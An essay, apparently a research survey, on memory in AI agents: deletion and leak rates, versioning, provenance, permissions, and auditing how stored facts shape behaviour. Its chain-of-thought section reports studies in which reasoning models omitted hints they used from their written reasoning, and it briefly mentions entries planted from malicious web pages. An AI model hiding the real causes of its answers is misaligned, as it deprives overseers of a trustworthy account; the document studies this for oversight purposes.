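Software can delete derived copies more reliably if it records where each came from. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested this in a simple system that tracked every copy, and deleting the copies along with their source left nothing to recover. In *MemLeak* (2026), which tests memories that include images, such tracking reduced leaks after deletion from 48.7% to 12.0%. A model that searched the remaining images for related content reduced leaks to 2.0%, but it flagged 21% of those images for removal. More thorough deletion can therefore remove many things users wanted to keep.

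Researchers have paid much less attention to these problems than to storing and finding information. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and recorded which operations each one covered:

| Operation | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
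| Undoing decisions based on stored information (rollback) | 27 | 6% |

One work can count towards several operations. The survey isn't a complete count of the field, but most of its searches targeted work on governance, so the search method is unlikely to explain the imbalance. None of the 27 works on rollback reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had been corrupted, or what resources it required. But the share of works on auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

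### Written reasoning as a readable memory

A chain of thought is also a readable record, and models often use it to keep intermediate results. But reading or editing it gives people control only to the extent that the answer depends on it, because correcting a step has no effect if the model would give the same answer anyway.

Researchers can test this by changing a reasoning step and checking whether the rest of the answer changes with it. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested 25 models this way on a task where every intermediate result had a known correct value. Larger models followed the altered steps more often, though the effect levelled off beyond a certain size. How often a model followed the edits had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on single steps.

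Models need to write out their steps to do this task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the role of written reasoning depends on how hard the task is. This fits the limit on what a model can compute in one pass. The text may have no effect on the answer to an easy question, but models can't follow a long series of rotations without it.

A different test adds a hint to the question and checks whether a model that used the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1 to 20% of these cases. The two findings are compatible, because an answer can depend on every written step and also on something the model never wrote down. Editing the steps can therefore change the answer even when reading them doesn't reveal an important cause of it.

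The same paper cites a comparison of 12 open models whose reasoning was faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Training method mattered more than size. This conflicts with the finding that larger models follow their written steps more regardless of later training, possibly because the studies measured different things. The paper also cites work in which rewarding only correct answers during training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. How well written reasoning works as a readable memory therefore depends partly on how developers train the model.

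### Versions, sources, dates and permissions

Developers of external stores have answers to most of these problems. The simplest is to replace old values with new ones. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends this for addresses, schedules and other facts that people revise, after finding that agents often received old and new values together and sometimes averaged them or picked the old one.

But overwriting can also lose useful details, as Mem0 found. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrote their notes at each step with agents that only added to them. After a website's rejection of an action was recorded, only 25.6% of the rewritten notes still mentioned it one step later. Agents that rewrote their notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to them.

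Cloudflare's service and Zhou and colleagues' system use *versioning*, which keeps old entries but normally retrieves only the current one. Poikarayil and colleagues' models sometimes chose old facts even when the statements were numbered, so the software may have to keep outdated entries out of a model's context to prevent the model from using them.

Validity dates help when someone asks about the past. Zep, a memory product built on the Graphiti software, keeps superseded facts in a *bitemporal* store, which records both when a fact was true and when the system learned it. If a user moved from Lyon to Oslo in February but first mentioned it in March, the February date shows where she lived on a given day, and the March date explains why the assistant still recommended a restaurant in Lyon at the end of February.

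*MoM* (2026) explains why replacing outdated facts is harder for an assistant than for an ordinary database. A database has fixed fields, so it is clear that a new home address replaces the old one, but an assistant has to work out that "my new place by the fjord" concerns the same fact as "User lives in Lyon". The language model that decides this can be wrong, and the model that answers can read only a few entries, so it may not see the history that would reveal the mistake. The paper proposes explicitly recording unresolved conflicts and letting the software reopen a decision when new evidence arrives.

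A record of where an entry came from (its *provenance*), like the one Mem0 keeps for people, can also help the agent. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links an agent's stored lessons to the records of the runs that produced them, so the agent can check the original. An administrator can also use these links to find and remove every entry that came from a malicious web page. The links can't prevent an error in the source itself, such as a date the user got wrong.

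Permissions limit who can write an entry and where the assistant may use it. For example, a company could let only the user's own messages create facts about her, and stop the assistant from using health entries when it writes to her employer. In their survey of memory in language models, Zhang and colleagues propose a fuller procedure. A change has to pass a threshold before it takes effect, and the company then releases it to users gradually and monitors it so that it can be reversed. These measures address planted entries and misuse, but they don't make a model rely on an entry that contradicts its training.

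### An audit that follows each edit

To find out how much control a store gives, an auditor would have to trace individual edits from the entry to the assistant's behaviour. Ding and colleagues propose a similar testing procedure, which scores changes to stored information and recovery from errors as well as answer quality. A full audit could use several hundred invented users with unusual facts and months of conversations, and test the assistant with both direct questions and tasks such as booking a flight. The auditor would edit a random half of the facts and leave the rest unchanged for comparison.

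| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The entry is correct | Compare it with what the user said, including cases where outside text said something else |
| The software retrieves it | Record which entries reach the model during tasks that need the fact but don't mention it |
| The model relies on it | Repeat each task with the entry, without it, and with a different value |
| No other copy contradicts it | Search all other records, then give the model everything that survives a deletion |

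*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) already makes the comparison in the third row to decide which memories an agent should use. For longer tasks, the auditor also needs a rule for what counts as use. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* counts a record as used if the agent says it took information from the record or acts on information that only the record supplied, even if the agent misunderstood that information.

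Some of the facts should contradict what the model learned in training. Some questions should be unrelated to the user, to detect entries that influence answers too much. The auditor should repeat the tests after the assistant's background process has rewritten its memories, since an old value could return from a transcript. In deletion tests, a copy of the system that never contained the fact would show how often the model can guess it.

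If edits changed behaviour reliably but the remaining records still revealed deleted facts, users would control what the assistant says but not what the company holds. If the model received the right entry and its answer didn't change, better storage wouldn't help, and developers would have to change the model or how it receives the entry. Outside researchers can test only the final behaviour of commercial assistants, as Jarin and colleagues did. To find where the failures occur, they would need access to the companies' retrieval logs and internal memories.
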